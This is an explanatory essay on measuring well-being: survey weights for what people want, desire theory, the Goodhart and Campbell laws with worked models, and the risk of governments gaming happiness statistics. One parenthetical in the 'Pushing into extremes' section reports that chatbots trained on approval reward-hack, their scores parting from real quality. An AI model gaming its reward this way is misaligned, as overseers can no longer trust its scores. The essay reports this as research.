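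The two answers agreed 83% of the time across all the scenarios, and the disagreements had a clear pattern. Among students who expected one job to make them happier than the other, 23% thought they would be happier with more sleep but would take the money, and only 1% did the reverse. In another scenario, 35% expected to be happier following their interests but would choose a more practical career. As a check, the researchers also offered a choice between an apple and an orange, which affected little besides enjoyment, and only 5% of the answers conflicted.

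Some of the conflict may come from asking one person both questions, since the average gap was about a third smaller when different people answered each. But the students' other predictions, especially about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status, also helped explain what they chose. Expected happiness was still by far the best single predictor, accounting for 38% of the variation in choices. Adding 11 other aspects of life raised this only to 41%. People in these surveys mostly wanted to be happy, but they would knowingly give up some happiness for other things.

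### Family, money and health

In 2014 the same group of economists applied the formula to a much longer list of 136 aspects of well-being, gathered from philosophy, psychology, economics and existing surveys. They had about 4,600 Americans choose between options that differed in a few of these aspects. Of the 108 aspects the economists ranked for personal choices, the well-being and happiness of the respondent's family came first, the respondent's own health second, and life satisfaction 11th.

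"Your success at accomplishing your goals" ranked only 56th, and not being lonely ranked 88th. Loneliness may still be terrible for lonely people, because the weights measure the value of a further improvement, and people with plenty of company have little left to gain. The low rank for goals is also not so surprising, because Ines wants an animal hospital rather than success at accomplishing goals in general, and no aspect on the list describes the hospital.

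The 2014 survey described changes in words such as "slightly higher" or "much higher". *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) used numbers instead. Respondents rated each aspect of their lives and then chose between changes of 1 to 8 points from those ratings. Someone who rated her financial security at 58 and her family's happiness at 68 might choose between raising the first to 62 and raising the second to 73.

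In the first version, from May 2025, Benjamin and colleagues reported 3,358 respondents and over a million choices, but they based their main estimates on the 896 people who had answered questions about all 126 aspects, making 574,282 choices. The latest version gives only the smaller figures and adds a range of estimates to allow for people giving socially approved answers. In the first version, they suggested that theories of well-being might put too much emphasis on happiness and life satisfaction. They now call both important, along with meaning, but find that respondents value family, money and health most, though not necessarily in that order.

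In the first version, all ten of the most valued aspects concerned children, partners or other loved ones. Parents valued a one-point improvement in their children's health as much as about 67 points of improvement in an average aspect, while a one-point improvement in life satisfaction was worth about two. Status ranked near the bottom. The respondents were American users of a website for paid online tasks, and were younger and more likely to have a degree than the general population.

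So when people choose for themselves, they often rank the items on objective lists highest. This is useful to a government that wants indicators most people would endorse. But it is weak evidence for objective-list theory, because a desire theorist would also expect people to want health and close families. The choices also don't always match the lists. Parfit's sample list includes moral goodness, but doing one's duty came 103rd out of 126 and feeling generous came 107th. Wording may explain some of this, since being "a good, moral person" who lives by her own values came fourth in 2014.

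The low weight on life satisfaction is also less damaging to surveys that measure it than it seems. Benjamin and colleagues (2026) told respondents to assume that only the named aspect would change (the instructions are in a web appendix). Gaining a point of life satisfaction therefore meant feeling better about a life with the same family, health and income. Researchers who use life satisfaction treat it as a summary of those other things, and respondents' choices don't show how good a summary it is.

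The instructions also limited the changes to the next year. Ines's plan takes ten years, so it could affect her answers only through things she has now, such as her sense of purpose.

### People who want little

Someone with low ambitions can easily get a high goal score. Weights based on choices offer some protection against this. For many aspects in *What Do People Want?*, people who rated their current level lower placed more value on each extra point. Benjamin and colleagues think these people want much the same things as everyone else but have more trouble getting them. An index with these weights would give a good deal of credit for helping them.

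For other aspects, how much people had was unrelated to how much they valued it, or people who had less also valued it less. The economists attribute this mainly to differences in taste. They may well be right about something like excitement, since people with quiet lives often prefer them that way.

But the same pattern would appear if people had stopped wanting what they could not get. An economist who surveyed the women in Andhra Pradesh before they began to demand clean water would have concluded that they didn't care much about it. The index would then have given water the least weight for the people with the worst supply.

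### Changing goals and mistaken predictions

In a 2013 study of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson found that both young and old people thought their personalities, values and tastes had changed a good deal in the past ten years, but expected them to change much less in the next ten. People may remember more change than there was, but anyone who bases a measure on long-term goals should expect some people to drop those goals.

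Suppose that at 21 Ines gives purpose a weight of 3 and company a weight of 1, and that by 31 she has reversed them. Over those ten years, her rating for purpose rises by 10 points and her rating for company falls by 8. The index rises by 22 with her old weights and falls by 14 with her new ones. Both sets of weights are her own, so the principle that people should judge their own lives does not settle which to use.

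Goal scores have the same problem. If Ines gives up hospital work at 25 because she has discovered that she prefers research, a score based on her original goal will count this as a failure. But if people are allowed to replace their goals, they can also erase real failures by deciding that they never cared about the old ones.

People may also keep a goal and be wrong about what it will bring them. In *Is Money Overrated?*, Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião (2026) asked 2,775 people how much a 20% rise in income would add to their life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer was 6.8 points, but the research the economists consulted suggests about 1. They then showed this research to a randomly chosen group of respondents, who lowered their estimate to 4.2 points, compared with 7.0 among the rest. About a third of the effect lasted a month. This group also became less keen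 on a job with 20% more pay and 20% longer hours, but only by 0.089 standard deviations, a very small change.

People therefore seem to value money partly because of a mistake, which an informed-desire theorist would want to correct. The correction might not be large, because people can want money for reasons that have little to do with their own satisfaction, such as supporting their parents. The students who chose the $140,000 job expected to be less happy in it, so they cannot have chosen it because they overestimated how happy the money would make them.

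Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião also checked whether people do what they say they would choose. An AI interviewer asked respondents about a real decision they were facing, such as whether to move to a better-paid job far from their friends, and turned it into a choice between two options. A month later, 71.5% had made the decision, and 74.3% of those had done what they said they preferred. Stated preferences are therefore an informative but imperfect guide to what people do.

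### Wants about other people

Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. Long afterwards, when Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger recovers, and Parfit never hears of it. Parfit's desire has come true, but it is hard to believe that this made his own life better. Some desire theorists therefore count only desires about the person's own life.

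That restriction is hard to apply to the most valued aspect in *What Do People Want?*, the health of one's children. A mother whose son recovers from an illness has less to worry about, and being his mother is a large part of her life. But she would also want him to recover even if she never found out, and that part of her desire resembles Parfit's. The survey didn't separate these two parts. For public matters such as clean air, Benjamin and colleagues asked respondents to consider only themselves and their loved ones, which removes concern for strangers but keeps concern for family.

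If a government added up everybody's index, it would count the boy's recovery once in his own index and again in each parent's, so treating him would appear to do more good than giving the same treatment to an orphan.

### Socially approved answers

Few people would admit in a survey to caring more about their status than about their children's health. To find out how much this embarrassment affects the weights, Benjamin and colleagues asked respondents to rate whether people would downplay wanting each aspect because it might make them look bad. Aspects rated as more embarrassing to want tended to have lower weights, and these ratings accounted for about 15% of the variation in weights between aspects, measured on a logarithmic scale.

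The difference is large at the extremes. On the trend line, the aspects most embarrassing to want, such as having a higher income than the people around you, would have about one-fifteenth the weight of the least embarrassing, such as your children's health. But statistically removing the trend left the order of the 126 aspects much the same.

Correcting people's answers may also go too far. People may look down on status-seeking because they think status is worth little, in which case the low weight they give it is accurate. The latest version therefore gives a range, from estimates based on the uncorrected answers to ones that probably correct too much.

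### How many choices would it take?

Willem van der Deijl (2017) argues in *Can welfare be measured with a preference-satisfaction index?* that an index of people's preferences would be impractical even if they answered honestly and knew exactly what they wanted. The index must use each person's own preferences, without limiting what she may care about, to be faithful to the theory. It should also show how large a gain is and allow comparisons between people, so that it is useful to a government. Meeting all these demands would take far more answers than anyone could give. With 129 aspects and only four levels of each, there are about 4.6 × 10⁷⁷ possible combinations to rank.

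The 2014 study avoided this by asking only about changes from people's present lives and by pooling the answers as if they all came from one person. Van der Deijl objects that pooling abandons the idea of judging each person's well-being by their own preferences. For example, if the pooled weights were 3 for health, 2 for not being lonely and 1 for purpose, Ines's index would fall by 16 over her year of night work instead of rising by 14.

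*What Do People Want?* partly answers this objection, because its statistical model estimates weights for each respondent, drawing on the rest of the sample where that person's own answers provide too little information. But the 896 respondents made about 640 choices each, and they were only about a quarter of the people who had passed the quality checks. The study also found that preferences varied a great deal within groups such as women or graduates and very little between them, which is evidence against pooling answers by group in order to ask each person fewer questions.

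Van der Deijl compares the 2014 index with ICECAP-A, a questionnaire that health economists designed to compare the benefits of health care and other services. It asks about five capabilities (stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment), with four possible answers for each. The 1,024 possible combinations are still too many for anyone to rank, so the designers asked a sample of the population to pick the best and worst features of various combinations. They used the answers to give each level of each capability a fixed value. A person's score is the sum of their five values, and ranges from 0 for no capability to 1 for full capability.

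A government can compare ICECAP-A scores between people and over time, and each person only has to answer five questions. But the scores use the same weights for everyone and leave out anything outside those questions. The questions cover what people are able to have and do, so Ines could truthfully give a high answer for attachment if she thinks she could make friends whenever she wanted. The hospital would affect her score mainly through the achievement question, and a student who felt equally able to achieve things but had no plans would get the same mark on that question.

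Economists have another way to respect each person's preferences and still compare people. Suppose a vet earns €40,000 a year and has a bad back. If she would consider herself equally well off with €34,000 and perfect health, her equivalent income is €34,000, which an economist can compare with a healthy colleague's salary. *Preference Elicitation Methods and Equivalent Income* (Da Costa, Fleurbaey and Decancq, 2026) reports that researchers have seldom applied the method, mainly because it requires detailed information about preferences.

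Equivalent income also assumes that the vet knows how much her back matters to her. If she can only place her equivalent income somewhere between €30,000 and €37,000, her preferences do not determine whether she is better or worse off than a healthy colleague on €33,000. Burone and Decancq show in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* (2026) that any method of completing the ranking in such cases involves a value judgement, so somebody other than the vet has to decide who should get help first.

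## Why does a good measure of well-being fail when it becomes a target?

A researcher who only wants to describe people's lives can use a rough measure, as long as it is usually higher for people whose lives are going better. Such a measure may not be enough for an organisation that sets out to raise it. The staff of Ines's residence could raise her Lubben score to 14 with phone calls that brought her no friends. Even an honest government that isn't gaming the measure can make people worse off while their reported well-being goes up.

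### Goodhart and Campbell

The British economist Charles Goodhart first made the point about money. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy, hoping to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had until then had the steadiest relationship with incomes. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a blog about central banking, Goodhart recalls that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. Goodhart meant this as a throwaway line and had no theory behind it.

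The social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar view of social statistics, arguably before Goodhart did. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives his version, which is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was an employment office that rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

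The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published in 1997. It is easier to remember than Goodhart's sentence but claims more, since Goodhart only said that regularities "tend to" collapse. It also doesn't explain why they collapse. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, points out that the original regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. For example, a student's number of contacts is a fair guide to her friendships as long as nobody is trying to raise it.

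Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which a measure can fail when it becomes a target: selecting for error in the measure (regressional), pushing the measure to extremes (extremal), mistaking correlation for cause (causal), and gaming by other people (adversarial).

### Selecting on error

Imagine a charity that tests 30 programmes for students and measures how much each one raises life satisfaction. Of the variance in the programmes' scores, 70% comes from real differences in how much good they do. The other 30% is independent error, such as whether the students happened to be having a good week. If both follow a bell curve, the best of 30 scores will typically be about 2 standard deviations above the average. The programme's expected true effect is smaller:

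0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) × 2 = 1.4

The remaining 0.6 is luck. If the average programme adds 0.30 points of life satisfaction and the standard deviation is 0.10, the winning programme will score about 0.50, but the charity should expect a gain of only 0.44 when it runs that programme again.

Testing more programmes still helps. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) shows that the share of the winner's lead that is real stays the same however many candidates there are. With 1,000 programmes, the best score would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and about 1.0 of that would be luck. The winner would be better than the top scorer among 30, but its score would exaggerate by more. In this simple case, the charity is right to choose the top scorer, and its only mistake is taking the score at face value. It can correct for this by multiplying the lead by 0.7 or testing the winner again on new students.

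Selecting the highest score does more harm when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one programme had a large trial and another had a small one. True differences between programmes account for 90% of the variance in scores from trials like the first, but only 50% in scores from trials like the second. If the first programme scores 1.5 units above average and the second scores 2, their expected true effects are 1.35 and 1.0 units above average. A charity that picks the higher score therefore picks the programme with the lower expected effect.

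The same thing may have happened to the central banks. A country that chose the measure of money with the steadiest past relationship was partly selecting for luck, so the relationship was likely to become less steady even if the target had changed nobody's behaviour.

### Pushing into extremes

Researchers learn how a proxy relates to well-being by studying ordinary lives, but maximising the proxy may take someone outside the range they studied. Suppose a person's well-being equals 10h − h², where h is her daily hours of company. Someone with no company scores 0, and someone with two hours scores 16. A researcher with data only on people within that range would conclude that each hour adds about 8 units, and would predict a score of 64 for eight hours. The actual score is 16, the same as for two hours, because by then she wants to be alone.

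In that example, the researcher's formula was too simple. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases where the formula is right for the observed range but the relationship changes beyond it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. A 0 to 10 scale has a similar limit, because someone who already answers 10 cannot report that her life has improved.

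Nozick's experience machine can be understood in the same way. Among people living ordinary lives, feeling good is decent evidence that a life is going well. An official who wanted the highest possible reports of happiness might eventually turn to drugs or machines, and unless hedonism is true, good feelings would then be much weaker evidence. (Chatbots trained on people's approval follow a similar course, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026): high scores go with real quality early in training but come apart from it later.)

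### Mistaking correlation for cause

If isolated older people die sooner only because illness both keeps them at home and kills them, a council that pays for daily phone calls will raise the number of contacts without lengthening anyone's life.

If the council treats the illness instead, people will get out more and live longer. But the number of contacts will then predict less accurately who is at risk, because it was linked to death through differences in illness. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that an intervention like this can do good and still make the proxy less useful for deciding what to do next.

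An organisation can also change the number directly. The council could count its own letters as contacts. A statistics office can raise survey results by reordering the questions. Ladder scores rose when Gallup stopped asking about politics first, and an office under pressure could make the same change and report the rise as progress.

### Gaming by others

In the cases so far, whoever sets the target makes the mistake. People who respond to the target can make the problem worse. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so awards marks for asking questions. Students who want the marks will ask questions even when they have nothing to ask, which may slow everyone down.

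Self-reports can also be gamed. HEPI's *When university metrics backfire* (2026) describes research into how academics and managers game performance measures, including by responding strategically to student satisfaction systems. Some of the academics may have been trying to survive in a demanding job, while managers wanted their university to compete. Governments judged by well-being figures have similar incentives to game them.

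People who game a measure can exploit the other mechanisms. In Krueger and Schkade's study, life-satisfaction answers two weeks apart correlated at 0.59. In a population with an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, people who answer 3 on one occasion would be expected to average 7 − (0.59 × 4), or about 4.6, two weeks later without any help. A charity paid according to how much its clients improve could therefore be paid for about 1.6 points of improvement per client by accepting only people who answer 3, without falsifying anything. Its funder could discover this by following similar people whom the charity did not help.

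### When does optimising a proxy still help?

The answer depends partly on how common very large errors are. In a bell curve, extreme values quickly become rare. About one value in 44 is more than 2 standard deviations above average, but only about one in 3.5 million is more than 5 above. Statisticians call such a distribution light-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as personal wealth, a few values are far larger than the rest.

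*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyzes what happens to the true goal as the required score rises. The table describes the paper's four outcomes in terms of well-being.

| Outcome | What happens as the required score rises | When it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Well-being keeps rising, and scores still help to rank the best options | True effects have heavy tails and errors have light ones |
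| Benign | Well-being keeps rising, but scores become useless for ranking the best options | Both follow a bell curve |
| Weak | Well-being never gets past some limit | Errors have heavy tails, true effects have light ones, and the two are independent |
| Strong | Well-being falls towards its lowest value | Large errors tend to go with small true effects |

The charity's 30 programmes are a benign case. Across all programmes, the correlation between score and true effect would be 0.84 (the square root of 0.7). Among the top 2.3%, it would be only about 0.46. The charity would gain a lot by choosing a programme from that group, but not much by deliberating over which one.

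A typing mistake roughly illustrates the weak outcome. If one programme in a thousand has a mistake in its records that adds 50 points to its score, anyone who searches a large database for the highest score will probably find one of these programmes, which is likely to be average in reality.

The strong outcome could occur in care homes if the worst managers coached residents hardest before a survey. The highest scores would then come from the homes where life is worst. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's mathematical example, the expected true value shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the required score and b describes the tail of the errors. If b is 3, doubling the required score cuts the expected true value to a quarter. A larger b means a lighter tail, so the true value falls faster in this example when the tail is lighter. Earlier work that treated errors as independent of the goal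 had found that heavier tails were worse. The outcome therefore depends on both how large the errors can get and whether they are largest where people are doing badly.

These results describe what happens as the required score increases without limit, but survey answers stop at 10. An answer on a 0 to 10 scale cannot be wrong by 50 points, so the weak outcome is less of a worry for surveys than for totals such as a programme's estimated benefit over a lifetime. The scale still does not protect against coaching in bad care homes, because the false answers would all be between 0 and 10.

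Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point at which a proxy fails in AI training. The same is true of well-being surveys unless someone has studied their errors among people with a reason to distort the results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation in past data does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the target, but even this analysis of catastrophic risks accepts that not every proxy becomes harmful.

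### Wrong weights, with no one cheating

A measure can do harm even if it contains no random error and everyone is honest. Benjamin, Cooper, Ori Heffetz and Miles Kimball argued this in a passage that was left out of their published paper but that Kimball posted in *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*. A government with a limited budget that aims to maximise life satisfaction will in effect look for things that raise satisfaction more than the rest of well-being. If people's answers give too little weight to the future, to people in other countries or to income, the government may spend too little on education, foreign aid or income support.

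A small model shows how large the damage could be. A government divides a budget of 10 between present comfort, a, and the future, b. People's true well-being gives the two equal weight, but their reported satisfaction mostly reflects the present:

- True well-being = 0.5√a + 0.5√b
- Reported satisfaction = 0.8√a + 0.2√b

The square roots mean that each extra unit of spending does less good than the one before.

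| Spent on the present (a) | Spent on the future (b) | Reported satisfaction | True well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.91 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.46 | 2.19 |
| 9.4 | 0.6 | 2.61 | 1.92 |

In the first three rows, satisfaction and well-being rise together. A researcher who had studied only countries like these would correctly report that satisfaction was an excellent proxy for well-being. A government that then made satisfaction its goal would continue past the even split until a was 16 times b (16 is the square of 0.8/0.2). Satisfaction would rise from 2.24 to 2.61, while well-being would fall from 2.24 to 1.92. With that split, the budget would have to grow by 36% to bring well-being back to 2.24, and satisfaction would keep rising as the budget grew.

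The weights in the model are invented. Some evidence supports their direction, since Benjamin and colleagues' respondents gave the future little weight when they answered most overall questions about their lives. But nobody knows how far a real government would overshoot.

Benjamin and the other three economists also write that we can be sure a single question won't backfire as a target only if we are sure its answer can never go up while well-being goes down. Probably no measure in use passes this test, and GDP certainly doesn't. They think traditional indicators overvalue income while life satisfaction undervalues it. Their argument is a good reason not to maximise life satisfaction alone, but it doesn't justify going back to maximising GDP.

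### Paying for only some of the work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a similar problem between employers and staff in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, a worker has several tasks and finds effort equally hard whichever task she spends it on, so paying her more for one task draws her attention away from the others. They discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover.

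Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the opponents could be right, because a fixed wage can be better than a bonus even when the employer has a good measure of one task. The case for rewarding a task gets weaker as the other tasks that compete for the worker's time become harder to measure.

The formula for true well-being also applies to a care worker with ten hours to divide between making residents comfortable today and helping them with exercises that will keep them walking next year. If her bonus depends only on today's comfort, she earns most by spending all ten hours on it, and true well-being falls to 0.5√10, or about 1.58. On a fixed wage she might divide her time about evenly, which would give about 2.24. This assumes she would do both jobs reasonably well without a bonus, which seems fair to assume of many nurses and teachers, though not of everyone.

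Under the model, dividing the work could also help. One employee could do the tasks that are easy to measure and get a bonus for them, while another did the rest, including the exercises, on a fixed wage. The bonus would then not distract the second employee from the exercises. Dividing the work would not help a government whose comfort and exercise programmes draw on the same budget, because a minister judged by satisfaction could still hire fewer people for the exercises.

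### Are objective indicators and goal scores safer?

Death records contain few errors, and a government would find it hard to persuade people to misreport them. So life expectancy is less exposed than life satisfaction to selection on error and to some kinds of gaming. But maximising it can still harm people. A health service that did so would give dying patients painful treatment they did not want.

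Other objective indicators are easier to distort, because somebody has to record them. Manheim describes how American insurers may pay to treat panic disorder but not generalised anxiety, which tempts clinicians to record panic disorder instead so that a patient can afford care. This may help the patient, but anyone who uses the records to count cases of panic disorder will count too many.

The greatest weakness of a single objective indicator is that it gives no weight to other parts of well-being. Life expectancy, for example, gives no weight to friendship. A longer list of indicators reduces the problem, but whoever chooses the indicators and their weights can still get them wrong, and a government that targets the list will then neglect whatever has too little weight.

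Goal scores have nearly the opposite strengths. Ines can give her animal hospital as much weight as she likes, so a goal score need not undervalue her future. But goal scores are very easy to inflate. Under Kiresuk and Sherman's formula, a patient who does exactly as expected on three goals gets 50. If her clinician had set each expected outcome one level too low, the same achievements would score +1 each and give her 63.7. A clinic paid by these scores could raise them with little need to lie, because a cautious forecast is easy to defend.

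A government that set out to satisfy as many wants as possible could also make progress by encouraging people to want less. Elster's fox would count as a success under such a policy. An index that weights health, company and other aspects of life by people's choices is harder to manipulate in this way, because it measures improvements in those aspects, not just contentment. But a government that maximised the index would still neglect the things that deprived people have learned not to want.

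### Which defences work against which problems

Using several measures helps most against random error. If the charity averages two scores that each contain 30% error, and the errors are independent, the variance of the error halves. The real share rises from 70% to about 82%, so a programme whose average score is 2 units above the rest has an expected true lead of 1.65 units. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining proxies for this reason. Asking the same student two questions in the same interview would help less, because her mood would affect both answers.

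Adding a second measure, even a poor one, can also help correct the weights. Suppose the government in the budget model adds 0.3√b, a rough indicator of long-term prospects, to its satisfaction measure. It would then spend about 7.2 on the present instead of 9.4, and true well-being would be 2.18 instead of 1.92. Most of the loss would disappear, although the future would still get too little weight. Manheim similarly argues that schools that test only reading and arithmetic would be less likely to drop art altogether if they also measured, even crudely, the time spent on it.

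Adding more measures does little to prevent gaming if people can exploit all of them in the same way. As Manheim says, testing pupils in more subjects does nothing to prevent cheating. Residence staff who can coach students on how to answer a question about satisfaction can also coach them on eleven other questions.

Limiting optimisation works best against extremes and wrong weights, where the harm comes mainly from going too far. In the budget model, moving from an even split to 7 and 3 raises satisfaction by 0.23 and lowers well-being by 0.05. Moving on to 9.4 and 0.6 raises satisfaction by only another 0.15 and lowers well-being by another 0.27. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, called Goldilocks' law. Under certain conditions, pursuing even a crude proxy improves results if whoever pursues it has sufficiently limited powers. A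 government can't get its own limit from this result, because the limit depends on facts about well-being that the government was using the proxy to avoid having to find out.

A common way to limit optimisation is to set a standard and offer no reward for exceeding it. But this encourages people to focus on those just below the standard. If the university wants every student to score more than 12 on the Lubben scale, staff will get more students above 12 by helping those who score 12 than by helping those who score 3. Limits can become targets too. Manheim cites airlines that, once they had to record crews' working hours, tried to keep those hours as close as possible to the legal maximum.

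Hiding or rotating measures helps prevent gaming, because people who don't know which questions will count have more reason to pursue the goal itself, provided they understand it. The economist John Kay, in *Grade inflation*, calls using different indicators and changing them frequently "the only antidote" to Goodhart's law. That is too strong, because rotation doesn't help when a government honestly pursues its measures but all of them undervalue the future. Secrecy also becomes less effective as people work out what earns rewards, and staff may reasonably object to being judged by rules they have not seen.

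The questions behind national statistics are particularly hard to hide or rotate, because the public needs to see them and changing them makes it hard to tell whether life has improved. People tend to give lower answers on the ladder than for life satisfaction, so if a country switched to the ladder, its well-being would appear to fall sharply. A statistics office could ask the same large set of questions every year and have an independent body randomly choose afterwards which ones count. This would preserve the trends, though a minister who had done well on the other questions would probably call it unfair.

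A government needs to test what happens when it changes something, or it may mistake correlation for cause. It can offer phone calls to a random half of isolated people and compare how both halves fare. A comparison group would also reveal the problem with the charity that recruits people on a bad day, because the people it turned away would improve too. But even a perfectly run trial can't correct the weights a measure gives to different parts of well-being. If the outcome is life satisfaction, a programme that makes people comfortable at the expense of their future will pass.

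Manheim's last resort is to keep measuring but stop rewarding the results. A university could use satisfaction scores to find residences that are doing well and ask their staff to advise the others, without paying anyone for a higher score. This removes much of the incentive to game the scores. But it is hard to guarantee that nobody will attach rewards to the scores later. Manheim's example is a phonics check for six-year-olds in Britain, which began as a way to identify children who might struggle to read and soon became a way to grade their teachers and schools.

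## Do official well-being figures stay reliable when governments are judged by them?

National well-being surveys could become unreliable, as the phonics check did. Most began as descriptions of how people were doing, but by 2013 the governments of Britain, France, Germany and China had said they wanted to pursue national happiness, as Bhutan had long before. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, argued that once a government makes a national happiness index its goal, nobody can trust the index any longer, even if it was accurate before. They expected both citizens and politicians to game it.

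### Answering a survey as if voting

Frey and Gallus accept that people answer honestly when nothing depends on the result, because nobody gains by lying. Passing influences such as the weather cancel out over thousands of respondents. But if the government has promised to raise the index, people can use their answers to make it look better or worse. A left-wing voter under a right-wing government then has a reason to say she is less happy than she is, and a supporter of the government has a reason to say he is happier than he is. No one can observe how happy they are, so lying has no consequences for them except perhaps a bad conscience.

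These distortions may partly cancel out, so Frey and Gallus do not predict whether the index would end up too high or too low. Suppose the 45% of people who oppose the government each lower their answer by half a point, while the 40% who support it raise theirs by half a point. The national average falls by only 0.025 points. Comparisons between regions would be distorted much more. If 70% of people in one region oppose the government and 30% support it, and another region has the opposite split, the first will score 0.4 points lower even if people in both are equally happy. After a change of government, it will score 0.4 points higher.

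When money depends on answers to well-being surveys, everyone in a region may have a reason to lie in the same direction. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, imagines a scheme that distributes tax revenue partly according to how satisfied each region's residents are. Residents of every region would then gain by reporting less satisfaction than they feel. Stutzer knows of no way to ask about well-being that gives people an incentive to answer honestly.

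However, any one respondent has only a tiny material incentive to lie. In a survey of 10,000 people, changing an honest 8 to a 0 lowers the average by 0.0008. The wish to express disapproval might be enough to make people lie anyway, since they also vote in elections that their own vote will almost certainly not decide. But Frey and Gallus assume, without offering evidence, that few people would have moral qualms about lying.

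### What a government could do to the index

In a companion paper, *Political economy of happiness*, Frey and Gallus (2013) consider how politicians who fear losing an election might react. They could make people happier, for instance by reducing unemployment, but they could also manipulate the index at every stage of its production.

| Stage | What a government could do |
|---|---|
| Before the survey | Use the media to improve the public mood |
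| Questionnaire | Ask about well-being before politics, and interview people in spring or on Valentine's Day |
| Sample | Leave out prisoners, immigrants or people with mental illness, and include visitors |
| Follow-up | Send reminders to people who are probably content, but not to those in areas of high unemployment |
| Analysis | Discard very low answers as insincere |
| Publication | Switch to a more flattering index, based for example on blood pressure or on time spent in a bad mood |

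Beyond these, Frey and Gallus mention outright fraud, such as inventing happy respondents, and even handing out a pill.

Selective follow-up could have a large effect even if every answer is truthful. Suppose half the population lives in prosperous districts and averages 7.8 for life satisfaction, while the other half lives in poor districts and averages 6.8. The true average is 7.3. If reminders raise the response rate to 50% in the prosperous districts and leave it at 20% in the poor ones, the survey's average will be about 7.5. Statisticians can correct this by weighting each district by its population, but the correction is harder if the happier residents within each district are the ones who reply.

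Frey and Gallus think the temptation to manipulate well-being figures would be stronger than with ordinary economic statistics, because voters would judge everything the government does by one number. This assumption is extreme, since no country's voters behave like that. They also note that people often know how prices and unemployment affect them, so propaganda may fail to convince someone who has just lost her job that life is improving.

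Frey and Gallus's evidence of actual manipulation comes from economic statistics such as unemployment rates and budget deficits, and they admit that only a "scant literature" covers its extent. They also cite Deaton's study of Gallup's political questions, which shows that question order can change a national average, but Gallup did not change the order to flatter a government. Frey and Gallus therefore show that governments would have a motive and an opportunity to distort a happiness index, but they only infer that governments would do so, and on a scale that makes the index worthless.

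### Does politics already distort people's answers?

Elections affect reported happiness. Lamar Pierce, Todd Rogers and Jason Snyder reported in 2016 that Americans who supported the losing party in the 2012 presidential election became much less happy for about a week, while supporters of the winning party hardly changed. This looks like real disappointment rather than an attempt to make President Obama look bad, since Republicans who wanted to do that had the same reason before the election and no reason to stop after a week. Democrats who wanted to make him look good had a reason to exaggerate their happiness, but apparently did not.

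Gallup's political questions also affected people's scores on the ladder, even though no American government had promised to raise those scores. Political feelings can therefore alter well-being figures even when nobody is trying to influence them. Asking about well-being first reduces that effect, but it would not stop someone who had already decided to punish the government by giving a low score.

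Under authoritarian rule, people may also be afraid to give a low answer. In 2024 Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick published experiments on support for the Chinese Communist Party. When asked directly, more than 90% of people expressed support. The researchers also gave people lists of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. By comparing answers to lists with and without a statement about the party, they estimated support at between 50% and 70% without knowing any individual's view.

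These experiments concern support for a party, and people may feel much freer to admit that they are dissatisfied with their own lives. That freedom could disappear if the party announced that satisfied citizens proved its success. In *Happiness And Public Policies*, a report for an expert group appointed by the king of Bhutan, Frey (2012) raised a different problem. He expected a national happiness index to be close to useless in a dictatorship because nothing would stop the rulers from manipulating it.

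A direct test of strategic answering would need to separate what people feel from what they tell a survey. *Do People Report Happiness Accurately?* (Andreoni, Bernheim and Jia, 2024) proposes asking people how happy they would feel after a particular event, and also how they would answer a survey question about their happiness after the same event. Any difference between the two answers suggests misreporting. Researchers could adapt this by telling a random half of respondents that the government will use the survey to judge its own success. If Frey and Gallus are right, the gap should widen in that half, and in opposite directions for the government's supporters and opponents. The method would still miss people who lie in both answers.

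### Are objective figures harder to falsify?

Frey argues that citizens can do little to distort national income figures, because these mostly record what people buy and sell. To mislead the statisticians, people would have to buy things they did not want. That is a good argument about citizens, but governments can falsify objective figures too.

Argentina is the best-known case. Frey and Gallus cite a 2012 report in *The Economist* that the country's inflation rate was close to 24%, not the official 9.7%. A pension raised in line with the official rate would have lost nearly 12% of its purchasing power in a year. The economist Alberto Cavallo compared official inflation with prices from the websites of large supermarkets in five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. The online prices rose about as fast as the official index in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela,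 but nearly three times as fast in Argentina.

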